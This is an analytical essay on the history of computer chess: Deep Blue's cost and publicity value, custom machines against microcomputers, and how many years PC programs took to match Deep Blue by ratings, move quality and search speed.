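Writing ten years after the match, Alterio put the cost of beating Kasparov at about $5 million. She gave no source or breakdown, but the figure is at least the right order of magnitude. Four people working for seven years, at an assumed $150,000 each per year with overheads, would have cost IBM $4.2 million. That would leave $800,000 for two versions of the chip, the supercomputer and the matches, so the $5 million probably excludes something.

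It may exclude the supercomputer, which was an ordinary IBM product that the company could reuse or sell. A few days after the match, an IBM publicist told the trade newsletter PR News that the machine's new owner had paid more than $1 million for it. PR News' *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?* reported that the buyer was still unnamed and that IBM was reconfiguring the machine, so IBM presumably sold the general-purpose computer without the chess chips.

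The prize money is easier to establish. Schaeffer and Plaat give a fund of $500,000 for the 1996 match and $1.1 million for the rematch, of which the winner received $700,000. IBM sponsored the rematch and its own machine won, so the main payment outside the company was the loser's $400,000. Ticket sales made little difference, bringing in at most $75,000 over six games, because the auditorium held up to 500 people and most paid $25 a game.

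IBM was mainly paying for publicity. The publicist said the company played the match because it expected so much interest. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, IBM estimated that the 1996 match was worth over $250 million in free favourable advertising and the 1997 match $500 million in free publicity. Hsu gave a figure of $2 billion in a talk in August 1998, according to *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998).

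All three figures are estimates by people at the company that paid for the project, and none comes with an explanation of how it was calculated. Companies often produce such figures by pricing news coverage at what the same space would cost as advertising. PR News reported more than a billion "impressions" (times someone might have seen a story) for the 1996 match. At $250 million, each impression would be worth up to 25 cents, or $250 per thousand, far more than advertisers usually pay. IBM's share price rose by more than $10 around the 1997 match, but nobody has shown how much of the rise was due to chess.

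Even so, the publicity was probably worth more than the machine cost. IBM's estimate for 1997 was $500 million, and just one percent of that would cover the $5 million cost.

Unlike Belle, Deep Blue was not a bargain for examining positions. Dividing $5 million by its average of 126 million positions per second gives about 4 cents for each position per second, compared with 11 cents for Belle. But a PC costing $3,000, another assumed figure, would have cost only 1 or 2 cents by the same measure in 1997. The comparison is rough because the PC program computed much less about each position and the $5 million seems to include years of salaries. No PC of the time could match Deep Blue's total speed at any price.

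### Against microcomputers, 1980 to 1994

Custom machines played against microcomputers in open championships, which accepted any program on any hardware. Some of the microcomputers were PCs, and others were dedicated chess computers, commercial products that ran a chess program on an ordinary microprocessor. An X in a dedicated computer's name usually marked an experimental version. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held a North American championship in most years, and a world championship took place every three years.

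These events had only four or five rounds, and the organisers paired programs with similar scores, so a custom machine seldom met more than two microcomputers. The table lists the recorded games between them.

| Year | Championship | Custom machines | Best microcomputer | Known games between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | North American | Belle, 4/4 | Chess Challenger X, 2.5/4 | Belle beat Challenger and MyChess |
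| 1984 | North American | Belle, 2.5/4 | Fidelity X, 3/4 | None |
| 1988 | North American | Deep Thought, 3.5/4; Hitech, 2/4 | Chess Challenger X, 3.5/4 | Deep Thought drew with Challenger and beat Mephisto; Hitech lost to Challenger |
| 1989 | World | Deep Thought, 5/5; Hitech, 3.5/5 | Mephisto X, 3.5/5 | Hitech won two |
| 1989 | North American | Deep Thought and Hitech, tied for first | Mephisto X, tied for third | Deep Thought lost to Mephisto; Hitech won two |
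| 1991 | North American | Deep Thought 2, 5/5; Hitech, 2.5/5 | M Chess, 4/5 | Deep Thought 2 beat M Chess and ChessMachine; Hitech beat ChessMachine and lost to M Chess |
| 1993 | North American | Hitech, 3/5 | Socrates II, 4.5/5 | Hitech beat ChessMachine and drew with BP |
| 1995 | World | Deep Thought 2, 3.5/5; Hitech, 3/5 | Fritz, 4/5 | Deep Thought 2 lost to Fritz and drew with WChess |

In 1980 Belle won all its games, but a bug delayed its win over Chess Challenger X. Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1980* records that the bug appeared once Belle's opponent had run out of checks. In a winning position, Belle moved its king back and forth for four moves while a white pawn advanced from a4 to within one square of becoming a queen, then gave checkmate just in time to stop it.

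Four years later Belle finished fifth, behind Fidelity X, a commercial machine. This was a surprise, because *Blitz Blasts Best* (Marsland, 1984) lists ratings of 2200 for Belle and 1900 for Fidelity X. But the two never played each other. Fidelity lost to Cray Blitz in the first round and then met weaker opponents, while Belle lost to Nuchess and drew with Phoenix, both university programs. The result shows Belle was no longer far ahead of the field, but it is poor evidence that the commercial machine had become stronger.

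Deep Thought restored the custom machines' lead, but the lead was not secure. Game AI Forum's *6th World Computer Chess Championship* lists it with a perfect score in 1989, a point and a half ahead of the best microcomputer. That November, it lost to Mephisto in the North American championship. The following year the two machines tied on four points, according to *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015).

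Hsu and Berliner argued about these results in May and June 1990, after Berliner (1990) published *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, about an event in the Netherlands where fourteen computers played fourteen people. Hitech scored 5 out of 6 and beat David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951. The next best computer scored 3. If their opponents had been equally strong, those scores would put Hitech about 280 rating points ahead, and Berliner said Hitech had faced the strongest opponents. However, six games leave a very wide margin of error.

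Berliner took the result as proof of what chess knowledge could do. Hsu replied that Hitech's rating was about what its speed alone would predict, and that the commercial programs were the real threat. He wrote that they were "rapidly catching up" and that he was "scared stiff". Among computers, only commercial programs had taken points from Deep Thought. He estimated that the best of them would be about 300 rating points stronger than the university machines at the same speed, assuming that a machine loses 200 rating points when it runs six times slower.

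His estimate lets us work out roughly how far ahead Deep Thought was. Berliner put the microcomputers' speed at a tenth of Hitech's or less, or at most about 12,000 positions per second. Deep Thought examined 750,000, at least 60 times as many, which was worth about 460 rating points by Hsu's rule. Subtracting the 300 points by which the commercial programs were better leaves a lead of about 160, enough to score 7 points out of 10 games. A machine with that lead should win most tournaments but sometimes lose to a microcomputer, as Deep Thought did.

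Hitech's speed hardly changed, so its results give some idea of how quickly the microcomputers improved. By Berliner's count it had scored 7 out of 8 against them by June 1990, and he blamed the one loss on a bug in a pattern recogniser. In the 1991 and 1993 championships it scored 2.5 out of 4. These are few games, but one would expect a decline if Hitech barely improved while its opponents got faster processors and better programs.

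IBM's faster hardware put Deep Thought 2 clearly ahead in 1991. It examined about 5 million positions per second with 24 chess processors and won all five games. Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1991* lists M Chess, on a PC with a 486 processor, in second place.

The game between Deep Thought 2 and M Chess was close for a long time. In notes published with Kopec and colleagues' report, Valvo wrote that M Chess could have defended much better by advancing a pawn to g5 on move 38, but that its search could not go deep enough to show why. Deep Thought 2 searched every line to about ten plies, and tactical lines further.

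The ratings that organisers used for seeding suggest a smaller lead than the machines' speeds do. Deep Thought 2 had a listed rating of "2550+" in 1991. Two years later the top seed was ChessMachine, an ordinary microprocessor on a card that plugged into a PC. Kuszmaul (1993), in *1993 ACM International Computer Chess Championship (with corrections)*, reported that it examined about 8,000 positions per second and had an estimated rating of 2495. Deep Thought 2 was about 600 times as fast, which by Hsu's rule should have been worth around 700 points, but the listed ratings differed by only about 55. The ratings were rough estimates, and the plus sign means Deep Thought 2's could have been higher, but they fit Hsu's view that commercial programs gained much more playing strength from each position they examined.

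Deep Thought 2 did not play in the 1993 ACM tournament, and Socrates II, running on a 486 PC, won. Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1993* lists it ahead of Cray Blitz, which ran on an eight-processor supercomputer, and a version of Hitech, which ran on its own special hardware. Deep Thought 2 returned in 1994 and won the title with 4 out of 5. Its only loss was a forfeit when its power failed, according to Hartston's *Chess: Deep Thought overcomes all* (1994).

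### Hong Kong, 1995

The eighth world championship took place at the Chinese University of Hong Kong from 25 to 29 May 1995, with 24 programs and five rounds. IBM entered Deep Thought 2 under the name Deep Blue Prototype. The machine stayed in the United States and received moves by telephone. Deep Blue's new chips did not exist yet, and Deep Thought 2 had been switched off for most of the previous six months because the team needed its host computer to simulate them.

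In a newsgroup post a few days after the event, *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, Hsu (1995) thought his team had begun with about a 50 percent chance of the title, while most others had about 4 percent. After four rounds the prototype had 3.5 points and Fritz, running on a 90 MHz Pentium PC, had 3. Hsu thought his team's chance had risen to about 90 percent by then, partly because its machine had easily beaten Fritz in test games. A win against Fritz would have secured first place, and a draw would have meant a tie with Star Socrates, a program for parallel computers.

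In the last round the prototype had White, and the game began with the sharp Sveshnikov variation of the Sicilian Defence. On its twelfth move, Fritz pushed a pawn to f4 before developing its bishop to g7, reversing the usual order. IBM's database included games with this move order, which showed that White should not castle on either side and needed to play a quiet pawn move, to g3 or c3. But the team had generated the opening book automatically from the database, and the book stopped just after Fritz's pawn move. The prototype therefore had to calculate its next move, and it castled.

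Hsu called this a serious blunder and blamed it partly on the hardware. Castling let Fritz force at least a draw by repeating the position, but Deep Thought 2's circuits could not detect repetitions. Hyatt pointed out in reply to Hsu's post that only the software that searched the early plies could do so. Hsu reckoned that this in effect made the search four plies shallower wherever a repetition mattered. The same fault had already led the machine into a bad move in its draw with WChess. Hsu said that earlier opponents had not been strong enough to exploit it.

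A few moves later the prototype had found g3, which Hsu thought might have held the position against Fritz, though perhaps not against Kasparov. Then the telephone connection failed. After a restart, the machine did not have enough time to find g3 again and pushed a pawn to c4 instead. This allowed Black's queen to join the attack on its king, and Fritz won the game. In *The blunders in 1995 chess programs, Deep Blue vs fritz*, a much later program scored the position at Black's sixteenth move as more than six pawns in Black's favour.

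The win brought Fritz level with Star Socrates on 4 points, and Fritz won a playoff game the same evening. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists the prototype third with 3.5 points, level with the programs Junior and Frenchess. Hitech came eighth with 3 points, the same score as the commercial programs WChess, Chess Genius and Rebel. ChessBase, which sold Fritz, could advertise that it had won a world championship open to every kind of computer.

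A single game changes an estimate of the lead only a little. Suppose 30 percent of games between two programs are draws. If one program is 200 points stronger, it should win about 61 percent and lose about 9 percent. If they are equal, each should lose 35 percent. A loss is therefore about four times as likely between equals. That is a reason to lower the estimate of the prototype's lead, but the results of a few test games could easily outweigh it. Hsu said his team had "pretty much clobbered" Fritz in test games, but he didn't give a score.

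The game is better evidence about how a much faster machine could lose. Fritz's opening preparation led the prototype out of its opening book at a bad moment. The other causes were a gap in the prototype's circuits and a broken telephone line. None of these required Fritz to search as fast as its opponent. IBM could correct most of these faults, and Hsu thought the loss was probably good for the project because the team would take opening preparation much more seriously.

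### One slow chip against two PC programs

In early 1997, while debugging a single Deep Blue chip, IBM's team was able to test the machine's chess knowledge without most of its speed. The chip ran at 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a Pentium Pro PC. According to Hsu, it played ten games against two leading commercial programs on such a PC and won them all.

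How large a lead does this imply? If the chip's chance of winning each game was p, its chance of winning ten in a row was p¹⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

Treating p as the expected score, and ignoring draws, the Elo formula gives

400 × log₁₀(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 180 points.

So with 95 percent confidence the chip was at least 180 points stronger. Hsu said about 200, which corresponds to 94 percent confidence. Allowing for draws raises the bound, because draws make ten wins out of ten less likely at any given expected score. In the extreme case where the chip drew every game it did not win, a 74 percent chance of winning would mean an expected score of 0.87 and a bound of about 330 points.

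The team played another 30 games with either a single chip or Deep Blue Jr., the version with 24 chips. Over all 40 games the IBM machines lost only two points, a score of 95 percent, which implies a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 510 points.

Hsu estimated the lead at 300 to 500 rating points, depending on the rating formula. Near a perfect score, a small change in the result changes the estimate a lot. One more lost point would have reduced the upper estimate to about 440. The 95 percent range for a score of 38 out of 40 is roughly 280 to 740.

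A single figure for all 40 games also combines results from very different machines. In the builders' tests, 24 chips searched 7 to 18 times as fast as one, so Deep Blue Jr. at full speed was about 50 to 250 times as fast as the slowed chip. At 200 rating points for each sixfold gain in speed, it should have been 440 to 620 points stronger than the slowed chip. Yet the machines scored 28 out of 30 in the later games, slightly worse than the slowed chip's 10 out of 10. The difference could easily be chance, and extra strength hardly changes the score of a machine that already wins nearly every game.

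Hsu warned that the rating had "no bearing on the real playing strength". In a quick look at the games, he had found serious positional weaknesses in the commercial programs, which the chips exploited repeatedly. Forty games won by repeating a few successful plans provide less information than forty independent games. They also show little about how either side would do against a person, who might not know those weaknesses or might find different ones in the chip.

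The tests are hard to check. Hsu did not name the two commercial programs, state the time limit, or publish any of the games with his results. He was also planning to sell a chess chip, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he himself gave the main reason to doubt his figures, and Fotland's notes on Hsu's talk the year before contain the same 10–0 score.

### What a win at equal speed can show

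Hsu said at that talk that the chip had won because of its evaluation function and the team's work on avoiding the usual weaknesses of chess computers. The ten games support his explanation. The chip did little pruning, so it probably searched less deeply than a program that used null moves. Since it also examined no more positions per second than its opponents, it must have made better use of the positions it did examine.

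In 1990 Hsu thought the commercial programs were 300 points better than the university machines at equal speed. By 1997 he estimated that a slowed IBM chip was at least 180 points better than two of those programs' successors. If both estimates are right, IBM gained nearly 500 points on the commercial programs without extra speed, though the two figures come from different machines and opponents.

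Even at equal speed, the chip did far more computing on each position than the PC. In his talk, Hsu estimated the chip's work on each position at about 10,000 ordinary instructions, while the PC had only about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles per position. At one instruction per cycle, a PC program that copied the chip's evaluation exactly would have run 8 to 20 times slower, which by the usual rule would have lowered its rating by 230 to 330 points. Copying the evaluation in software would therefore have made the program weaker if the evaluation added 180 points, but stronger if it added 500. The tests don't establish which figure is right, but they do show why a detailed evaluation suited special circuits.

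The results also can't simply be added to the benefit of Deep Blue's speed. The full machine averaged 360 to 900 times as many positions per second as the PC. This would be worth 410 to 480 points at the 126 points per ply that Heinz measured, or 660 to 760 at 200 points per ply. Adding at least 180 for the evaluation gives a total lead of 600 to 900 points or more. If Deep Blue played at about 2875 against Kasparov, the best PC programs would then have been rated between about 1950 and 2300. That can't be right, because Kopec and colleagues judged that all but two of the twelve entrants in 1991 already played clearly at master level, and PCs had become much faster since then.

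In games against people, the custom machines' lead over PC programs was probably 300 to 400 rating points at most. ChessMachine's estimated rating of 2495 in 1993 was already within 380 points of Deep Blue's performance rating in 1997, although the two ratings come from different scales and Deep Blue's is based on six games.

Kasparov had expected a smaller lead than that. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he prepared badly for the rematch because he would not believe that Deep Blue could play much better than the programs on sale. In the second game, Deep Blue could have won material with a queen move, but that would have given him counterplay. It searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, then chose a quiet bishop move to e4 that kept its advantage and prevented the counterplay. Kasparov wrote weeks later that no other program had been able to judge the position correctly, though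 he had hinted that a human was helping the machine and so had reason to make its play sound extraordinary. He resigned the game in a position where he could have forced a draw. Both he and Deep Blue had missed the draw, which lay slightly beyond the depth of the machine's search.

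## How long did PC programs take to catch up?

PC programs took between three years and more than 24 to catch up with Deep Blue, depending on the criterion. IBM retired the machine after the 1997 match (Rediff, 2003) and it never played again, so all later comparisons are indirect. The only known games between Deep Blue's chips and PC programs are the 40 test games of 1997, which the PC programs lost heavily.

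| Criterion | First to meet it | Date | Years after Deep Blue's win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves about as accurate as Deep Blue's | Deep Junior | 2000 | 3 |
| Drawn match with a reigning world champion | Deep Fritz | 2002 | 5 |
| Match win against a reigning world champion | Deep Fritz | 2006 | 9 |
| Computer rating above the highest human rating | Rybka 1.2 | 2006 | 9 |
| As many positions per second | An ordinary desktop processor | After 2021 | More than 24 |

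### Matches against champions

PC programs played both Kramnik and Kasparov at tournament speed. Kramnik had become world champion by beating Kasparov in 2000, but Kasparov was still the top-rated player in 2003.

| Match | Program's score | Hardware | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, Bahrain, 2002 | 4–4 | Eight 900 MHz processors | 3.5 million |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, New York, 2003 | 3–3 | Eight processors | 3 million |
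| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, Bonn, 2006 | 4–2 | Two dual-core Intel processors | About 8 million |

The scores come from ChessBase, Chess Scotland's *New York* (2003) and FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). Rediff gives Deep Junior's speed, and the Coding Horror forum thread *Chess: Computer v. Human* quotes the 2006 figures.

Sources disagree about the speed of the 2002 machine. Ajedrecista found references to 6 million positions per second (*Is there any official information about that on the Internet ?*). A lower figure comes from an email that ChessBase's support staff sent to Vinvin (2020, *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002 ?*). This figure is more believable because ChessBase's own engineer observed that speed when he installed the program, and he was not very impressed by it.

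Deep Blue searched an average of 126 million positions per second, 16 to 42 times as many as these programs. The computers used in the 2002 and 2003 matches were PCs only in a loose sense, since few customers owned one with eight processors. The 2006 machine was much closer to one they could buy.

The programs played too few games to show whether they were stronger or weaker than Deep Blue. Including a 2–2 draw between Kasparov and another version of Fritz in late 2003, they scored 13 points out of 24, or 54 percent, compared with Deep Blue's 58 percent in 1997. Even Deep Fritz's 4–2 win over Kramnik is less decisive than it looks, because Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game. If he had drawn that game and the others had gone the same way, Deep Fritz would have won 3.5–2.5, the same score as Deep Blue.

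According to ChessBase's *Kramnik*, before his first match against Deep Fritz, Kramnik had looked at Deep Blue's six games from 1997 and was "completely sure" that Deep Fritz was stronger. He had practised against Deep Fritz, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he also had a match to promote.

### Passing the highest human rating

In July 2003, Shredder 7.04 became the first program rated above 2800 on the SSDF list. ChessBase's *The first chess program to break 2800!* (2003) gives its rating as 2810, plus or minus about 35 points. Shredder 9 later reached 2821 after 704 games, according to Karlsson's *SSDF Comments*. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* treats Shredder 9 as the program that passed human level in 2005.

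That date is a little early if the standard is Kasparov's record rating of 2851. Rybka 1.2 passed it in 2006 with 2902, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses that year. A separate German list, from CSS, put Rybka 1.1 above 2900, 94 points ahead of the next program.

These ratings are hard to compare with human ones, because games between programs alone can't link a rating list to the human scale. In a discussion that Laight started with *Chess Tiger* (1999), Hyatt pointed out that if monkeys played only other monkeys, some of them could have ratings above 2800.

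SSDF therefore needed games against people to set the level of its list. Its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, quoted in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003), said that from 1991 to 2000 SSDF based the level on 337 tournament games that computers had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. By 2000 it was clear that the best programs were scoring worse against people than the list predicted, so SSDF took 100 points off every rating. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records six earlier reductions between 1985 and 1989. The seven reductions total about 280 points, and the wiki records no increases.

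The reduction in 2000 was based on only about 100 games against people whose average rating was below 2400. Using those games to decide whether a program is stronger than a player rated 2851 requires extrapolating more than 450 points beyond that average.

Sonas, a statistician, thought the ratings on the list had begun to drift upwards again by 2003. He estimated that its top programs were gaining about 70 points a year. Against people, however, the top programs' performance rating rose from 2647 in 1998–2000 to 2709 in 2001–2003, a gain of 62 points in three years instead of about 210. He suggested that a program searching 17 moves deep has a big advantage over one searching 15 because it finds everything the other finds and more, but that the extra depth matters less against a person, who isn't looking that far ahead. Programmers could also buy older programs and prepare openings against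 them, which raised a new program's rating without helping it much against people.

The choice of human opponents also affects a program's performance rating. In *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003), Sonas described two tournaments in Argentina in which Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 each time. Its opponents' average rating was 2445 in one, which gave a performance rating of about 2740, and 120 points lower in the other, which gave only 2620. Sonas found that programs did worse than expected against much weaker players and better than expected against players above 2600. Deep Blue's performance rating of about 2875 came entirely from games against Kasparov, so it may overstate the machine's strength compared with ratings from ordinary tournaments.

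An error of 100 points in the SSDF list would move the crossing by several years. Without the reduction in 2000, Deep Fritz 7 would have passed 2851 by the end of 2002. If the ratings were lowered by another 100 points, Rybka 1.2 would have had only 2802. Rybka 2.3.1, the leader in 2007, would also have fallen short, with 2823 instead of the 2923 listed by SSDF (2020). The crossing would have come in 2008, when SSDF began using faster computers. By then, even the second-placed program, Deep Fritz 11, had 3085, according to ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*.

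Games against people fit a catch-up date of 2006 better than 2008. Fritz and Junior scored 10 points out of 16 against human opponents in Bilbao in 2004 and 2005. Deep Fritz's 4–2 score against Kramnik corresponds to playing 120 rating points better than he did. In Noomen's test games, Rybka 2.2 was about 108 rating points stronger than Fritz 10, which is from the same generation as the Deep Fritz that played Kramnik. Games between programs may exaggerate that gap, but Rybka was very probably stronger than any human player by the end of 2006.

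### Checking Deep Blue's moves

Judging Deep Blue's moves directly with later programs avoids the problem of different opponents. Regan used Rybka 3 to score nearly every legal move in each position. He also used a statistical model of how often players at each level choose the best move, the second best and so on, trained on thousands of games by people rated from 1600 to 2700. The rating at which the model best matches a player's choices is that player's "intrinsic performance rating". Regan left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

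| Year | Player | Opponent or event | Moves | Rating from move quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 205 | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2000 | Deep Junior | Dortmund tournament | 300 | 2845 ± 165 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 221 | 3055 ± 140 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 148 | 2855 ± 275 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 208 | 2985 ± 160 |

By this measure, Deep Junior had drawn level by 2000. Deep Fritz then came out 205 points ahead in 2002, but the margin of error on that difference is

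√(190² + 140²) ≈ 236 points,

so chance could explain it. Regan's own conclusion was that ordinary hardware and software reached championship quality not long after IBM retired Deep Blue.

His method may favour PC programs. He warned that it measures how closely a player's choices resemble Rybka 3's, and that it measures accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent. Fritz and Junior were selective programs from the same commercial tradition as Rybka, and might agree with it more often than Deep Blue does for that reason alone. The true lag was therefore probably longer than the three years he estimated.

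An amateur check by JBNielsen, *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, reached a similar rating for Deep Blue with a simpler method. JBNielsen gave Rybka 4 thirty seconds per move and measured how much each player's choices lost, in pawns. In the first game of the 1996 match, for example, Deep Blue lost 1.41 pawns over 34 moves, or 0.04 per move, while Kasparov lost 0.18 per move. JBNielsen then converted the average loss per move to a rating, which for the 1997 match was 2837 for Deep Blue and 2658 for Kasparov.

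Both studies make the 1997 match look more one-sided than it was. Regan's ratings, 2850 for Deep Blue and 2585 for Kasparov, predict that Deep Blue would score 4.9 out of 6, and JBNielsen's predict 4.4. Deep Blue actually scored 3.5. In JBNielsen's thread, another user called the size of the gap "obviously wrong" and blamed the use of a single program as judge. The studies also differ on Deep Blue's progress. Its rating rose 124 points between the two matches in JBNielsen's figures and fell 65 in Regan's, although the 1997 machine was faster and had a better evaluation function. Differences of about 100 points in such ratings clearly mean little.

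Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, compared individual moves in the logs IBM had published with the choices of Komodo 8 on a desktop PC, and found that Deep Blue had made very few serious mistakes even by the standards of 2015. In the fifth game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to h5 on move 11, which Kasparov took as evidence of human help. Komodo picked the same move at first, then changed after a couple of minutes to a queen move that it scored almost the same.

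Deep Blue's one bad mistake in that game was to offer an exchange of queens on move 29. In its log, the exchange scored only slightly higher than a rook move, at +0.16 against +0.05. Komodo chose the rook move, and the exchange led to a lost position. Kasparov then missed the win on move 44. Deep Blue had not predicted the winning move either, though Komodo found it in under four minutes. If Kasparov had found it, and the last game had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3.

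Deep Blue very rarely blundered, so Silver attributed Komodo's superiority mainly to its choosing slightly better moves many times. His figures imply that Komodo examined 4 to 9 million positions per second, at least 14 times fewer than Deep Blue.

### Positions per second

Deep Blue kept its lead in speed far longer than its lead in playing strength. *A closer look at chess scalings* lists 71.5 million positions per second for Stockfish 8 on an AMD 5950X, a 16-core desktop processor, in 2021. That is 57 percent of the 126 million that Deep Blue averaged 24 years earlier.

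The same program examined 127,000 positions per second on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. Its speed on desktop processors therefore doubled about every 2.4 years. If that pace had continued, a desktop processor would have passed Deep Blue's average in about 2023 and the often-quoted 200 million in about 2025. Those dates may be too early, because much of the earlier gain came from the increase from one processor core to sixteen, which manufacturers can't repeat cheaply. Newer versions of Stockfish can't extend the series, because since version 12 the program has evaluated positions with a neural network and does a different amount of work on each one than earlier versions did.

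Two programs can count very different numbers of positions per second on the same processor. The Coding Horror thread reports 36.4 million positions per second for Fritz's speed test on the 5950X, about half of Stockfish's figure. Programs differ in how much they compute for each position and in what they count as a position. By Fritz's count, Deep Blue was still 3.5 times as fast as the 2021 processor.

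The gap is larger still if the unit is the work done on each position. At the 5950X's base speed of 3.4 GHz, its 16 cores have

16 × 3.4 billion / 71.5 million ≈ 760

clock cycles for each position. If each core completes two or three instructions per cycle, Stockfish 8 uses roughly 1,500 to 2,300 instructions. The estimates that Hsu and his colleagues gave for doing a Deep Blue chip's work in software ranged from 2,000 to 40,000. By the highest of them, the 2021 processor would need about 20 times as long to do what Deep Blue did for each position.

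Deep Blue searched less efficiently than modern PC programs because its search was full-width and its chips had no transposition table. It typically evaluated each position more fully, but it had to examine more positions to reach the same depth. PC programs could therefore match its play while examining only a small fraction as many positions per second.

### The lag at lower levels

Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought each played at a level that no microcomputer reached until years later. SSDF's year-end rating lists give a rough date for when microcomputers caught up with each machine. SSDF lowered its ratings by 100 points in 2000, and the lists in common use apply that reduction to earlier years as well. Chess Tiger, for example, was rated 2696 in December 1999 but now appears at 2594. The table shows the catch-up dates with and without the reduction.

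| Level | Custom machine | First microcomputer, with the reduction | Lag in years | First microcomputer, without it | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | Belle, 2203, 1982 | Mephisto Genius 2.0, 2235, 1993 | 11 | Mephisto Portorose, 2238, 1990 | 8 |
| 2400 | Hitech, 2405, 1988 | Hiarcs 6.0, 2418, 1997 | 9 | MChess Pro 5.0, 2406, 1995 | 7 |
| Grandmaster | Deep Thought, 2552, 1988 | Chess Tiger 12.0, 2594, 1999 | 11 | Fritz 5.0, 2560, 1998 | 10 |
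| World champion | Deep Blue, 2875, 1997 | Rybka 1.2, 2902, 2006 | 9 | Shredder 7.04, 2891, 2003 | 6 |

The better column depends on the period. SSDF set its original level from games that microcomputers played against people between 1987 and 1991, so the unreduced figure is probably better for Belle's level. For the next two levels, the reduced figures agree better with the programs' results against people. Sonas put the top programs' performance at 2444 in 1995–1997 and 2647 in 1998–2000. With the reduced figure for Deep Blue as well, the lags are 8, 9, 11 and 9 years.

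The lag grew slightly up to Deep Thought and then shrank slightly, but the changes are small enough that imprecise ratings could explain them. The lag behind Deep Thought was the longest because the custom machines improved so quickly in 1988. Hitech passed 2400 in July, and Deep Thought was playing at grandmaster level before the end of the year. Microcomputers took about two years to go from 2400 to grandmaster level.

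Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought had US ratings, which SSDF thought were about 50 points higher than Swedish ones. Subtracting 50 points would shorten Belle's lag by a year in the column with the reduction but would not change the other two lags. There is more doubt about the 2400 level, because the organisers of the 1993 North American championship estimated ChessMachine's rating at 2495, which would cut the lag behind Hitech to five years. But SSDF rated a version of ChessMachine at 2174 at the end of 1992, or about 2274 without the reduction, so the organisers' estimate was probably too high.

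Phones took much longer to reach Belle's level, but caught up with Deep Blue fairly quickly. In about 2005, SSDF tested a chess program on a mobile phone for the first time, Chess Genius on a Siemens SX1. Karlsson gave it a rating of 2162 after 116 games. Allowing for the difference between Swedish and US ratings, that is about the strength Belle had 23 years earlier. Pocket Fritz, another phone program, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in 2009. Regan rated the quality of its moves at 2905 ± 165, slightly above his figure for Deep Blue's play 12 years earlier.

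## How much of the catching up came from faster processors and how much from better programs?

Each year's best programs usually ran on that year's PCs, so a rising rating combines gains from faster processors with gains from better software. Separating the two requires running a program on hardware from a different period. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind. He wanted to know how quickly software improves in general, and chess has an unusually long and consistent record.

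### Two experiments that can disagree

Christiano proposed two matches between an old chess program and a new one. In one, the old program runs on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter slows the new program until the two play equally well. In the other, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter gives the old program more computing power until it catches up. Either match measures the improvement in software as a multiple of computing power.

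The two multiples can differ greatly because extra speed adds less to a program that already plays well. Suppose the new program is 200 rating points stronger than the old one on any computer. This gain is worth one doubling of speed on a slow computer, where each doubling adds 200 points, but ten doublings, or 1,024 times the speed, on a fast computer where each adds only 20.

Some improvements also work only on bigger computers, for instance because they help only in deep searches or need more memory than an old PC had. The new program would gain little from them in a match on old hardware but would benefit fully on new hardware. Christiano therefore wanted to count adaptation to bigger computers separately from software that is better on any computer.

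### A modern program at old speeds

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, forum user hippke (2020) estimated how well a newer chess program would have played on old hardware. He used Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 that did not yet use a neural network. He limited the number of positions it could search and had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs. He then converted the search limits to processor speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and the speeds to years. Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 manages about 70 MIPS, so hippke concluded that a desktop PC could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

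MIPS is a poor guide to how fast a processor runs a chess program. In his 2021 revision, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke instead used measurements of Stockfish on old processors, which moved the date to about 1997. The PC programs of the day didn't reach that level until about 2006, so he estimated that better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

The new date depends heavily on how long the computer may think. One row of hippke's table gives Stockfish a rating of 2977 when it searches 136,500 positions per move. The next row, with half as many positions, gives 2802, just below Kasparov's record of 2851. The following table uses the higher row and hippke's own processor speeds:

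| Time per move | Positions per second needed | Nearest processor | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 760 | 33 MHz 386, at 1,000 | Before 1989 |
| 22.5 seconds | 6,100 | 75 MHz Pentium, at 6,200 | 1995 |
| 5 seconds | 27,300 | Between the Pentium and a 500 MHz Pentium III, at 127,000 | About 1997 |

Kasparov's matches and the SSDF tests allowed about three minutes a move. At that pace, hippke's figures put the crossing before 1989, at least 17 years before the PC programs of the day reached the same point. His own date of 1997 fits a computer with only about five seconds a move.

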